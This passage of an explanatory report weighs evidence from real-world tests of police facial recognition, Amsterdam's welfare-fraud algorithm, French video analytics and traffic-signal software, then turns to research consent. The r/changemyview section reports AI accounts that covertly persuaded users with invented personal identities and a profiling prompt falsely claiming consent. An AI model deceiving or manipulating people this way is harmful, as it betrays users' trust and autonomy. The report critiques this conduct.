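The two studies could have measured the same advantage. Suppose that similarity scores follow a bell-shaped curve and that Black volunteers score, on average, a quarter of a standard deviation higher than white volunteers. If the software recognises 50% of white volunteers in poor conditions, it will recognise 60% of Black volunteers. If it recognises 88% of white volunteers in good conditions, it will recognise 92% of Black volunteers. The gap shrinks from ten points to four because there is less room for improvement.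 If so, good photographs and lighting would reduce both the disparity and the number of misses.

NPL used a watchlist of about 180,000 photographs, far larger than any the police use, to produce enough false alerts to study.

| Threshold | Recognition rate | False alerts, all volunteers | False alerts, Black volunteers | False alerts, white volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 3.52% | 0.12% |
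| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1.71% | 0% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.54% | 0% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 0.18% | 0% |

The ethnic difference in false alerts was statistically significant at thresholds of 50 or below, but not at 55. There were only seven false alerts at 55, involving three volunteers, two Black and one Asian, so the test could have detected only a very large difference. The difference at lower thresholds is a reason to suspect that some difference remains at 55.

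Cambridge also recorded six false matches, four of them involving Black volunteers, who made up 24% of the observations. If the six matches were independent, at least four would involve Black volunteers by chance about 3% of the time. But several may have involved the same person, as in NPL's test, and chance would then be a more likely explanation. The Cambridge report called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. Jennings nevertheless says the study found no disparity in incorrect identification.

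The Cambridge study suggested lowering the threshold, which would find more wanted people and might narrow the gap in recognition. But a lower threshold produces more false alerts, and in NPL's test these fell mostly on Black women. With a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 50, about one Black woman in 375 would trigger a false alert, well above Essex's limit. With a watchlist of 1,800 at the same threshold, it would be about one in 3,700. A force with a short watchlist can therefore lower its threshold and cause far fewer false alerts than a force with a long one.

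### The pause and the return

Essex Police paused deployments on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. Jennings attributes the pause to those alerts but also lists it among the force's responses to the Cambridge study. The force's statement to journalists mentioned only the possible bias. An audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, made the pause public in March 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

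During the pause, Corsight adjusted its software to reduce the difference in recognition, and the force made the system reject small, low-resolution faces. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against setting the threshold below 50 or above 55, and the force kept it at 55. Corsight adjusted the software after the Cambridge test, so the 50.7% figure may no longer describe the system.

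Essex Police resumed live facial recognition deployments in April 2026. The next 22 deployments scanned more than 353,000 faces and led to 173 alerts, 143 officer interventions and 57 arrests, according to ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026). None of the matches were false, according to a company announcement cited in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

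At first sight this contradicts NPL's headline false-alert rate of 0.017%, which would mean about 60 false alerts among 353,000 faces. The threshold was 55 in both cases, so it cannot account for the gap. Watchlist size accounts for most of it. Each photograph on a watchlist is another chance for a stranger to resemble someone, so the false-alert rate rises roughly in proportion to the list's length. NPL's 0.017% is for a list of 18,000, while Essex's lists in 2026 averaged about 2,200:

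expected false alerts = 60 × 2,200 / 18,000 ≈ 7

The estimate of seven false alerts is very uncertain because it rests on NPL's three misidentified volunteers. If seven were the expected number, Essex would see no false alerts less than one time in a thousand. If the true rate were one standard error lower, Essex could expect fewer than two, and would see none about one time in six. Just over half of NPL's volunteers were Black or Asian, as were all three who were misidentified, so a whiter crowd would probably produce fewer false alerts. The new limits on image quality may also have helped.

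It is also hard to be certain that every alert was correct. Officers did not intervene after 30 of the 173 alerts, so the force presumably had only an operator's comparison of two pictures to judge those by. Even if all 30 were wrong, the false-alert rate would be about one in 12,000 faces, well within the force's limit. The deployment log on the force's website lists one "incorrect intervention" on a day with no incorrect alerts. Officers may have approached the wrong person after a correct alert, which a false-alert rate does not count.

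The force's published results don't show how many wanted people the system missed, but the volunteer studies make an estimate possible. If all 173 alerts were correct and the system recognised 89% of wanted people, about 20 walked past undetected. If it recognised 51%, nearly 170 did.

Taylor advised that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would raise recognition by 1.7 percentage points and false alerts by 0.23, which matches NPL's results for its list of 180,000. With Essex's shorter lists and 353,000 faces, the change would find three to six more people and produce about ten more false alerts. The increase in false alerts may be smaller, since the vans have produced fewer than NPL's figures predict. Keeping the threshold at 55 is defensible on these numbers, but improving the photographs and camera positions could achieve much more than changing it.

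### The British Transport Police pilot

British Transport Police, which polices the railways, scanned over 330,000 faces in its pilot and got one alert, which was false. That is an excellent false-alert rate per face scanned, but the system made no correct alerts. At Essex's rate of one correct alert per 2,000 faces, it would have made about 160.

Either very few people on the watchlist walked past, or the system failed to recognise them. The first explanation is more likely if the system worked even moderately well, because with a recognition rate of 51%, the chance of missing five wanted people in a row is about 3%. But if the cameras were badly placed or the photographs were poor, dozens of them could have passed unnoticed.

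The force could settle this cheaply by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras. If 20 people each did so ten times, the force would know its recognition rate to within roughly ten percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the system missed the same few people every time. A high rate would mean the problem was the watchlist or the location, and a low rate would mean it was the equipment. Repeating the test whenever the software, cameras or location changed would also show whether the system had started missing more people, which could otherwise be mistaken for fewer people on the watchlist passing by.

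### The case for and against

Police argue that the technology does an existing job better. Essex Police compare it to asking an officer on a busy high street to look out for 1,000 people from a folder of photographs. People are poor at this kind of task. Policing Insight reports error rates as high as 32.5% and 34% in two standard tests of matching unfamiliar faces. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, credits the London deployments between January 2024 and September 2025 with more than 1,300 arrests, including for rape and domestic abuse. The system also finds missing people, and Essex Police say it almost immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match.

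The arrests are a real benefit, but their number alone does not show how much the cameras added. Officers might have found some of these people at home, or made other arrests if they had not been staffing the van. A fair benchmark would be the number of wanted people the same officers find in the same hours by ordinary methods. In Essex, police scanned about 6,200 faces for each of the 57 arrests.

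People are poor at matching faces, which also undermines one of the safeguards, the operator who checks each alert. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), research for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that reviewers' ability to catch false matches depends on the software and its security settings. This may be because a strict threshold removes obvious errors and leaves close lookalikes, which are the hardest for a person to reject.

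Civil-liberties groups object to the scanning itself, even when it makes no mistakes. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, compares walking past the cameras to taking part in an identity parade without being a suspect. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, also finds that police use the technology disproportionately in areas with more Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity residents than the London average. Those residents would then face more scans and more false alerts even if the software were equally accurate for every ethnic group. Measuring error rates cannot resolve the objection to scanning itself, and resolving the objection to unequal use also requires a record of where police deploy the cameras.

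Opponents also doubt the benefits. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, cites a Cambridge finding that the Essex deployments had no noticeable effect on crime. The finding is evidence against claims that the deployments deter crime, but a van that visits a town for a day could still catch a dangerous person without measurably changing the local crime rate.

The technology is spreading while these disputes continue. In January 2026 the Home Office announced an increase from 10 vans to 50. In August, eight civil-society groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its planned introduction of the technology (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath on 25 November, with equipment and expertise from South Wales Police. Help from an experienced force should prevent some beginners' mistakes,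 but the new force can't assume it will get the same recognition rates, because these vary too much between streets, cameras and photographs.

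## City pilots with a planned evaluation: Amsterdam, Paris and traffic signals

Cities often run a pilot to evaluate a system before deciding whether to keep it. Amsterdam tried software that selected welfare applications for investigation, found that it did no better than the city's own staff, and dropped it. France tried software that looks for signs of danger in security-camera footage around large events. The software led to very few interventions, but parliament has extended the experiment until 2030. Google's Green Light advises cities on traffic-signal timing.

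### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to investigate the application. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to take over that decision from caseworkers. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those they investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

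Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, but they trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could still have learned the investigators' prejudices.

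The developers also had to decide how to define fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four fairness measures for the first version of the model. In the table, a "sound" application is one that did not need investigating.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
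| Share of all applicants that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applications that were sound | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

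Equalising that measure would still leave some groups worse off. If *p* is the share of a group's applications that need investigating, then

share of sound applications flagged = share of all applicants wrongly flagged / (1 − *p*)

The table implies that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. If the model wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, it would pass the city's test. But it would flag 28% of the sound applications from Dutch people and 37% of those from non-Dutch people, so honest non-Dutch applicants would still face a higher risk of investigation.

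In May 2022 the city ran a closed test of the model on about a year of past applications. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few authorities do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

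The developers then reweighted the past cases used in training. Among cases that had needed investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for sound cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western applicants and errors, and the two groups' shares of wrongful flags became almost equal. It did not reduce the bias against men, and it widened a gap between parents and other applicants. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

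The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop it, calling the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables in response to the council's earlier comments but went ahead with the project.

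### What the live pilot found

For a few months in 2023, the city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications to test whether the model was unbiased and better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. In the closed test, the original model had been biased in the opposite direction.

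A plausible reason the model flagged too many people is that more than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold could easily have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Some of the gap may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean that about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged 20% instead, chance would be a much less likely explanation. The stronger argument against Smart Check is that it was built to improve on the caseworkers and failed to do so.

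Even that comparison was weaker than it should have been. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The city could have avoided this problem by randomly assigning half of the applications to caseworkers and half to the model.

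Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

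The results did change the decision, since the Participation Council had made a similar objection 20 months earlier without stopping the project. Politics also mattered, because nobody wanted to defend another biased algorithm after the childcare scandal. The project was also fairly easy to stop, because the city had spent roughly €535,000 and its caseworkers could return to their old process at once.

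That process has its own bias, against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. Its *Researchworthiness* page in the government's Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use but still states that the model can select applications "better than a staff member".

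### Algorithmic video surveillance in France

The French railway company SNCF has about 70,000 security cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. Software could help by alerting them to the images that need attention. A May 2023 law allowed police, transport companies and towns to try such software until 31 March 2025, at sporting, recreational and cultural events with a high risk of terrorism or serious injury. The law was timed for the 2024 Paris Olympics, and it banned facial recognition.

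A government decree listed eight kinds of event that the software could look for. The findings in the table come from *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the Comité d'évaluation, which parliament created to evaluate the experiment.

| What the software looked for | Committee's verdict | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A person or vehicle in a forbidden area | Generally satisfactory | SNCF had 660 correct alerts and 233 false ones |
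| Movement in the wrong direction | Generally satisfactory | Paris police had 21 alerts, none of them false |
| Overcrowding | Generally satisfactory | Paris police had 401 alerts, 42 of them false |
| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain | Too few alerts to judge |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | SNCF had 206 correct alerts and 423 false ones |
| Firearms | Uneven | In Cannes, people scratching their noses caused false alerts |
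| Fires | Very unsatisfactory | The software confused fires with car lights and illuminated signs |
| A person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | In Cannes, it mistook the pavement for a person |

Many correct alerts were useless. During the Olympics, SNCF's software sent 270 alerts about abandoned objects, and 102 of them were correct. But 81 of these were for cleaning equipment, which left 21 worth checking. The Paris transport company RATP had 1,569 correct alerts of all kinds during the Games, and its staff passed only 14 of them to the control room.

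The number of incidents the software missed is mostly unknown. To count them, somebody has to watch the same footage and note what the software overlooked. The committee repeatedly asked for this on at least a sample, but Paris police did no such tests on their own initiative. At the committee's request, they checked one day at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, where the software had detected two police patrols in a forbidden area. No other patrol had been there that day, so the software had missed none. The committee would also have liked staff to stage incidents, for example by leaving a bag or walking into a closed area, much as researchers plant volunteers to test facial recognition.

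The alert settings may also have concealed failures. Some operators set the overcrowding alert to trigger only above five people per square metre, partly to avoid bothering their staff. The film festival in Cannes then produced no overcrowding alerts, which could mean that the crowds were safe or that the threshold was too high.

### How much the cameras helped

The experiment led to very few interventions that would not have happened anyway. The committee counted one by Paris police and seven by SNCF, three of them before the Games. RATP had a few more. In Cannes, officers checked a weapon alert and found a blunt sword won at a funfair.

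Police and transport companies explained that Paris was so full of officers during the Olympics that they usually noticed trouble before the software could help. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, on an uninhabited island with no permanent patrols. Rain also caused errors, because technicians had adjusted the cameras in good weather.

Cannes provides the best evidence that a longer trial would give better results. At the film festival in May 2024, the software raised 37,194 alarms. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required sending anyone to the scene. By the Christmas market, the town had chosen lower cameras and adjusted the software, and false alarms had fallen. The software also detected soldiers' rifles, which it had previously missed. It still made many mistakes, and the only weapon it led police to was the funfair sword.

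The committee called the operational benefit "limited but real". It included people from the police, SNCF and RATP, members of parliament and independent experts, and it got most of its figures from the software's users. Paris police collected no statistics during the Olympics, saying officers had not yet got used to the software. The committee started work after the government had chosen the suppliers, and it had to report before the last tests took place.

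Nobody had stated in advance how many false alarms or how few interventions would count as failure. The committee considered it a political decision, outside its remit, whether to end the experiment, extend it or make it permanent.

### Two extensions

In September 2024, the head of the Paris police told members of parliament that he strongly favoured renewing the experiment and would push for it. The committee did not report until January 2025.

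Parliamentary reports then treated the weak evidence as a reason to continue. The Sénat, the upper house, found the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. It favoured an extension, partly because all the users supported the technology and because the committee had found no breach of civil liberties. A report from the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, also concluded that it was too early for a verdict and that this justified an extension.

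Parliament first extended the experiment to 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Olympics in France, although the new end date fell well before those Games. In 2026 it passed a broad security law known as RIPOST. Article 50 extends the experiment to 2030, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that campaigns against the technology. France's Constitutional Council approved almost all of the law that summer.

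The new law also makes the experiment much larger. Police can now use the software around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, even when no event is taking place. Permits used to last a month at most but can now last three, and the authorities can renew them for as long as the threat persists. As of September 2026, the government had not yet published the list of places, and it was unclear whether the evaluation committee would continue.

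Longer permits address a valid criticism of the first experiment, that technicians often had only a few days to adjust the cameras. But they would produce better evidence only if someone also counted the events the software missed and compared places with and without it. As La Quadrature du Net points out, a system with indefinitely renewable permits could become almost permanent while remaining legally experimental.

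### Green Light and the timing of traffic signals

Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to estimate how traffic moves through a junction. It then recommends signal timing changes, which the city's engineers can accept or reject. Google said in October 2023 that the project covered 70 junctions in 12 cities, and that early figures suggested up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions.

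These are Google's own figures, and "up to" describes the best result, so the typical improvement could be much smaller. Google bases them on its driving data and calculates the emissions with a model rather than measuring roadside air.

A simple before-and-after comparison could easily exaggerate the benefit of new signal timing. Suppose a junction normally causes 1,000 stops an hour, but nearby roadworks raise this to 1,200 for a month. If engineers choose the junction because of that month, stops will fall by 17% when the roadworks end, even if the new timing does nothing.

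For an independent check, a city could ask for recommendations for 40 junctions, apply them at a random 20 and let a university compare the two groups. The researchers should also measure queues at neighbouring junctions and the time pedestrians wait to cross, because a faster route for cars can lengthen both. The trial would be cheap because engineers only have to change the signal timings, and they can change them back just as easily if the results are poor.

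### How a pilot becomes permanent

A pilot is harder to stop once the city has bought the equipment. Officials may want to continue just to avoid admitting that they wasted the money. That is a mistake, because the money is a sunk cost, which they can't recover either way. But a pilot can also lock in a poor system when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose a camera system costs €2 million to install and €300,000 a year to run, and produces benefits worth €400,000 a year. Over five years it would cost €3.5 million and return €2 million, so no city should buy it. But once a pilot has paid for the installation, running the system gains €100,000 a year, so it makes sense to keep it.

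Authorities that already have the equipment may also press for legal permission to use it. Nice, Marseille and other French cities had acquired video-analysis software before the 2023 law set any rules for it. The department of Loire-Atlantique installed such a system on the Saint-Nazaire bridge in June 2023 and went to court when the state refused to authorise it.

Five of the six SNCF staff who watched the camera feeds wanted the trials to continue. RATP asked for permanent permits in some places and for software that could detect fights, and Paris police regretted that they could use the system only at special events. These requests came from people who knew the system well, and some were reasonable. But users' ideas for improving a system don't establish whether it is worth having, and the 2026 law met several of their requests without settling that question.

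The lack of a threshold matters most. French officials could attribute each disappointing result to the rain, the height of the cameras or the number of police on the streets. Many of these explanations were probably correct, and de Koning could have made a similar case for Smart Check. But if every bad result justifies more testing, no result can lead officials to drop the system.

An end date does not solve this problem. France's experiment had one from the start, and parliament moved it twice. A better law would have set standards for each of the eight uses, for example that at least half of the alerts must be correct and that the software must detect four out of five staged incidents. Any use that failed would automatically lose its authorisation. The standard for correct alerts alone would have required SNCF and RATP to stop looking for abandoned objects but let them keep detecting people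 on the tracks.

Amsterdam did not publish a numerical threshold either, but it had promised that Smart Check would do better than caseworkers, which gave it a clear standard for judging the pilot. The caseworkers were also still there to take over. A city that dismisses its staff or lets their skills lapse during a pilot may have to keep the software even if the results are bad.

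## Consent of the people who are part of the test

The volunteers who walked past police cameras in Chelmsford, London and Cardiff agreed to take part in a test, but most people in live tests never do. Some have accepted a company's terms of service, which may permit research in general without describing any particular experiment. Others have accepted such terms, or joined an online forum, and don't know that the version they see was randomly assigned. Bystanders, such as pedestrians near a robotaxi or passers-by whose faces police scan, have not agreed to anything and usually cannot opt out.

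Medical research normally requires informed consent. People learn what the researchers will do and what the risks are, agree freely, and can leave at any time without penalty. Companies that test software on the public rarely meet this standard. Many keep their products in "continual beta" and improve them by watching how people use them. Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) that this makes users experimental subjects without the institutional checks that protect patients.

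### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread between friends online. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users, and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For control groups, it hid posts at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

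When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, they wrote fewer positive posts and more negative ones, and the opposite happened when it hid negative posts, according to Research Live's *Emotion proves contagious on Facebook*. The effect was tiny. Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. A random user from this group would write less positively than a random control user about 50.6% of the time. The researchers measured the words people wrote rather than their moods, so some people may have matched their friends' tone without feeling any different.

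The effect was small, so serious harm to most users is unlikely, but that does not justify the lack of consent. Nobody knew beforehand how large the effect would be, and a few people, such as those who were already depressed, could have been affected more than the average user.

The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. This argument is weak because users could not have learned from a general data policy that the company would hide their friends' cheerful posts for a week. Users who did not know about the experiment also could not opt out. Their friends were affected too, since some of the friends' posts reached fewer people.

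No ethics board reviewed Facebook's experiment in advance. In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) explains that Cornell University's board judged a review unnecessary because Facebook had collected the data before the Cornell researchers became involved. As a private company, Facebook did not have to seek approval. After a public outcry, the journal PNAS published an expression of concern about informed consent and the opportunity to opt out, but it did not retract the paper.

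Researchers could study emotional contagion without altering anyone's feed. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain, which changes the emotional content of people's Facebook posts, and checked whether posts by friends in dry cities changed as well. Kramer co-wrote the paper, which appeared three months before the disputed one. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) analysed what Twitter users had seen and written in an ordinary week, and cited the ethical problems of manipulating feeds. Neither method can measure the effect of a particular change to Facebook's ranking, which is the best argument for an experiment. But the company could have asked for volunteers, as Meta did in 2020.

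The gap in ethics review has not closed. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes a later experiment that used Meta's A/B testing tool to compare vaccination advertisements in six countries. The researchers did not seek consent, and a review board at the University of Texas approved this because only Meta handled data about individuals. Vaccination advertisements are unlikely to hurt anyone, but the same reasoning would excuse a much riskier experiment, because it depends on who handles the data rather than on what happens to the people.

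### AI accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three ways of writing these replies.

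| Replies | What the AI model used | Share that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post itself | 17% (12–23%) |
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses about its author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% (13–25%) |
| Community style | Training on past replies that had earned deltas | 9% (5–14%) |
| Human | – | 3% (2–3%) |

Profiling the people who wrote the posts was one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, but it produced no measurable benefit, since a difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. The comparison with human replies is also less reliable than it looks. The researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had replied to because someone later deleted them.

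Some of the replies may have persuaded people through invented life stories. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 archived comments from the experiment and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a domestic violence shelter worker and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

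On 17 March 2025 the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment, and on 26 April the moderators told the users. The moderators also complained to the university that the researchers had manipulated members without asking and had broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the rules. They defended the study by citing the topic's importance, said they had checked every comment for harm, and argued that disclosure would have made the study "unfeasible".

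Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full, but this advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The same article reproduces the instructions for the model that profiled users, which falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The moderators also alleged that the researchers began personalising replies without a further ethics review, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

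The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. After the story became public, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university promised to investigate and to adopt a stricter review process, in which it would consult online communities before experiments.

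Other researchers have since shown that people can consent to a study of AI persuasion without learning every detail in advance. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent but did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers warned participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, and a chatbot then covertly argued against their views for weeks.

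The Zurich researchers could reply that people behave differently when they know they are in a study. That is a drawback, but the moderators regularly help researchers who approach them first, and they could have reduced the problem by asking members to agree to a few months in which some replies might come from AI. The moderators say they would have refused this experiment, which suggests that the researchers could have guessed the answer and avoided asking.

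Consent from the people who posted opinions would not have covered everyone affected. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, argued that the experiment had harmed the forum itself, because members may no longer trust that they are debating people.

### The pedestrian beside a robotaxi

California's rules on robotaxis address consent only for passengers. The state's Public Utilities Commission requires companies to have a "passenger notice and consent plan". In January 2026 it asked whether companies should update the plan before carrying passengers in purpose-built driverless vehicles, and what passengers should be told about driver-assistance systems. Waymo replied that companies using such systems should obtain each rider's consent before the trip. Pedestrians get no such notice and give no consent. At the time, the commission did not allow children to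 ride alone in driverless cars, but children walking to school could still encounter them.

In March 2018, an experimental Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road near Tempe, Arizona. Uber could not have asked for her consent, because nobody could have known that she would be there. Mollen's thesis calls this the identification problem. Uber could at least have informed the public about the tests, but neither the company nor the state did.

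Individual consent would be impractical even if companies could identify everybody. If 999 of every 1,000 residents agreed to robotaxis, and a car passed 1,000 randomly chosen residents in a day, the chance that all of them had agreed would be only 37%. A strict consent rule would therefore let a few people keep the cars off the streets. Applied consistently, it would also ban learner drivers and new models of ordinary cars.

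The consent standard still makes sense for people a company can identify and ask, such as passengers, chatbot users and forum members. Pedestrians need some other protection instead.

### Approval on behalf of everyone

One proposal is to let a group of representatives consent for the people at risk. Van de Poel objects that if the representatives must all agree, each has a veto, and if a majority is enough, the result is hardly informed consent. The representatives may also lack the information they need, because some risks of a new technology are unknown to everyone.

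Van de Poel instead proposes 16 conditions based on four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly. The table applies the most relevant conditions to the pedestrian.

| Condition | What it could mean for a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Testers have first used other reasonable ways to learn about the risks | The company has checked on a track what the car does after hitting a dummy |
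| They contain harm and scale up deliberately | A few slow cars come before a citywide fleet |
| They are able and willing to change or stop the test | Someone can take the cars off the road the same day |
| Democratically legitimate bodies approve it | Officials who answer to voters issue the permit |
| The people affected know about the test and can influence it | Residents hear about it beforehand and can object at a public meeting |
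| Vulnerable people get extra protection, stay out of the test or particularly benefit | Cars meet a stricter standard near schools |
| Risks and benefits are fairly shared | Pedestrians get safer streets, since they don't get the ride |
| Harm is reversible, or victims receive compensation | An injured pedestrian does not need to prove a software fault |

Under these conditions, a robotaxi can be acceptable even though the pedestrian never agreed to it. Waymo's crash record supports the claim that its use is fair, because its cars have injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to. Uber's 2018 test is much harder to justify, because the public did not know about it and the safety monitor was looking at a phone.

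Van de Poel recognises that collective approval can become a tyranny of the majority, in which a city accepts danger to a few people for everyone else's convenience. The conditions on influence, withdrawal, vulnerable people and fairness are meant to prevent this, but van de Poel does not rank them or say which democratic body should decide. In Austin, the state authorities and the school district both answer to voters, and both had some claim to represent schoolchildren. The state allowed Waymo to operate, while the district wanted Waymo's cars off the road when children travel.

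A technology also becomes less experimental as people gain experience with it, though not in every respect. Van de Poel gives the example of nuclear power, where people have decades of experience operating plants but very little with storing waste for 10,000 years. By the same reasoning, Waymo's ordinary driving in Phoenix is no longer very experimental, but a new software release or a fleet's behaviour in an earthquake still is. Approval for ordinary driving should not automatically cover the other two.

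### The same rules for companies and universities

If a university and a company test identical cars at the same crossing, a pedestrian faces the same danger from both. Yet the university may need approval from an ethics board, while the company may not. Mollen argues that similar research should meet similar ethical demands whoever runs it, and rejects four possible reasons for treating companies differently:

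- Their research is not always less risky, as the Uber crash showed.
- They often work in the same places as academics.
- Both groups may pursue profit, curiosity or a social benefit.
- Their researchers' professional roles are not clearly different enough to justify lower standards, though Mollen considers this point unsettled.

Unequal rules also encourage evasion, because a university that could not get approval for an experiment could let a company run it and then analyse the "existing" data. Mollen points out that others could do this on purpose, but does not accuse the Cornell researchers of having done so.

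The argument for equality does not by itself establish how strict the common standard should be, since regulators could instead relax the rules for universities. Mollen favours stricter rules for companies but concedes that there is little evidence on whether ethics review prevents harm. The Reddit experiment gives reason to doubt that it does. A committee reviewed the experiment and gave sensible advice but had no power to enforce it, so giving companies the same kind of committee would achieve little.

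A platform with more than ten million users can probably afford to review every experiment it runs, though companies may object that they run thousands each year. If one reviewer spent an hour on each, 10,000 experiments a year would take five or six full-time staff. Most tests, such as a new button colour, would need only a few minutes. A full board could then concentrate on experiments that try to change people's moods or opinions, deceive them, or put them in physical danger.

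### The objection to experiments

Stricter rules could discourage companies from testing changes without discouraging them from making those changes. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argues that people judge experiments too harshly. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues report 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and can print it on their badges or put it on a poster. People generally accepted either choice for the whole hospital, but more objected when the director assigned patients at random to compare the two. Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion", according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*.

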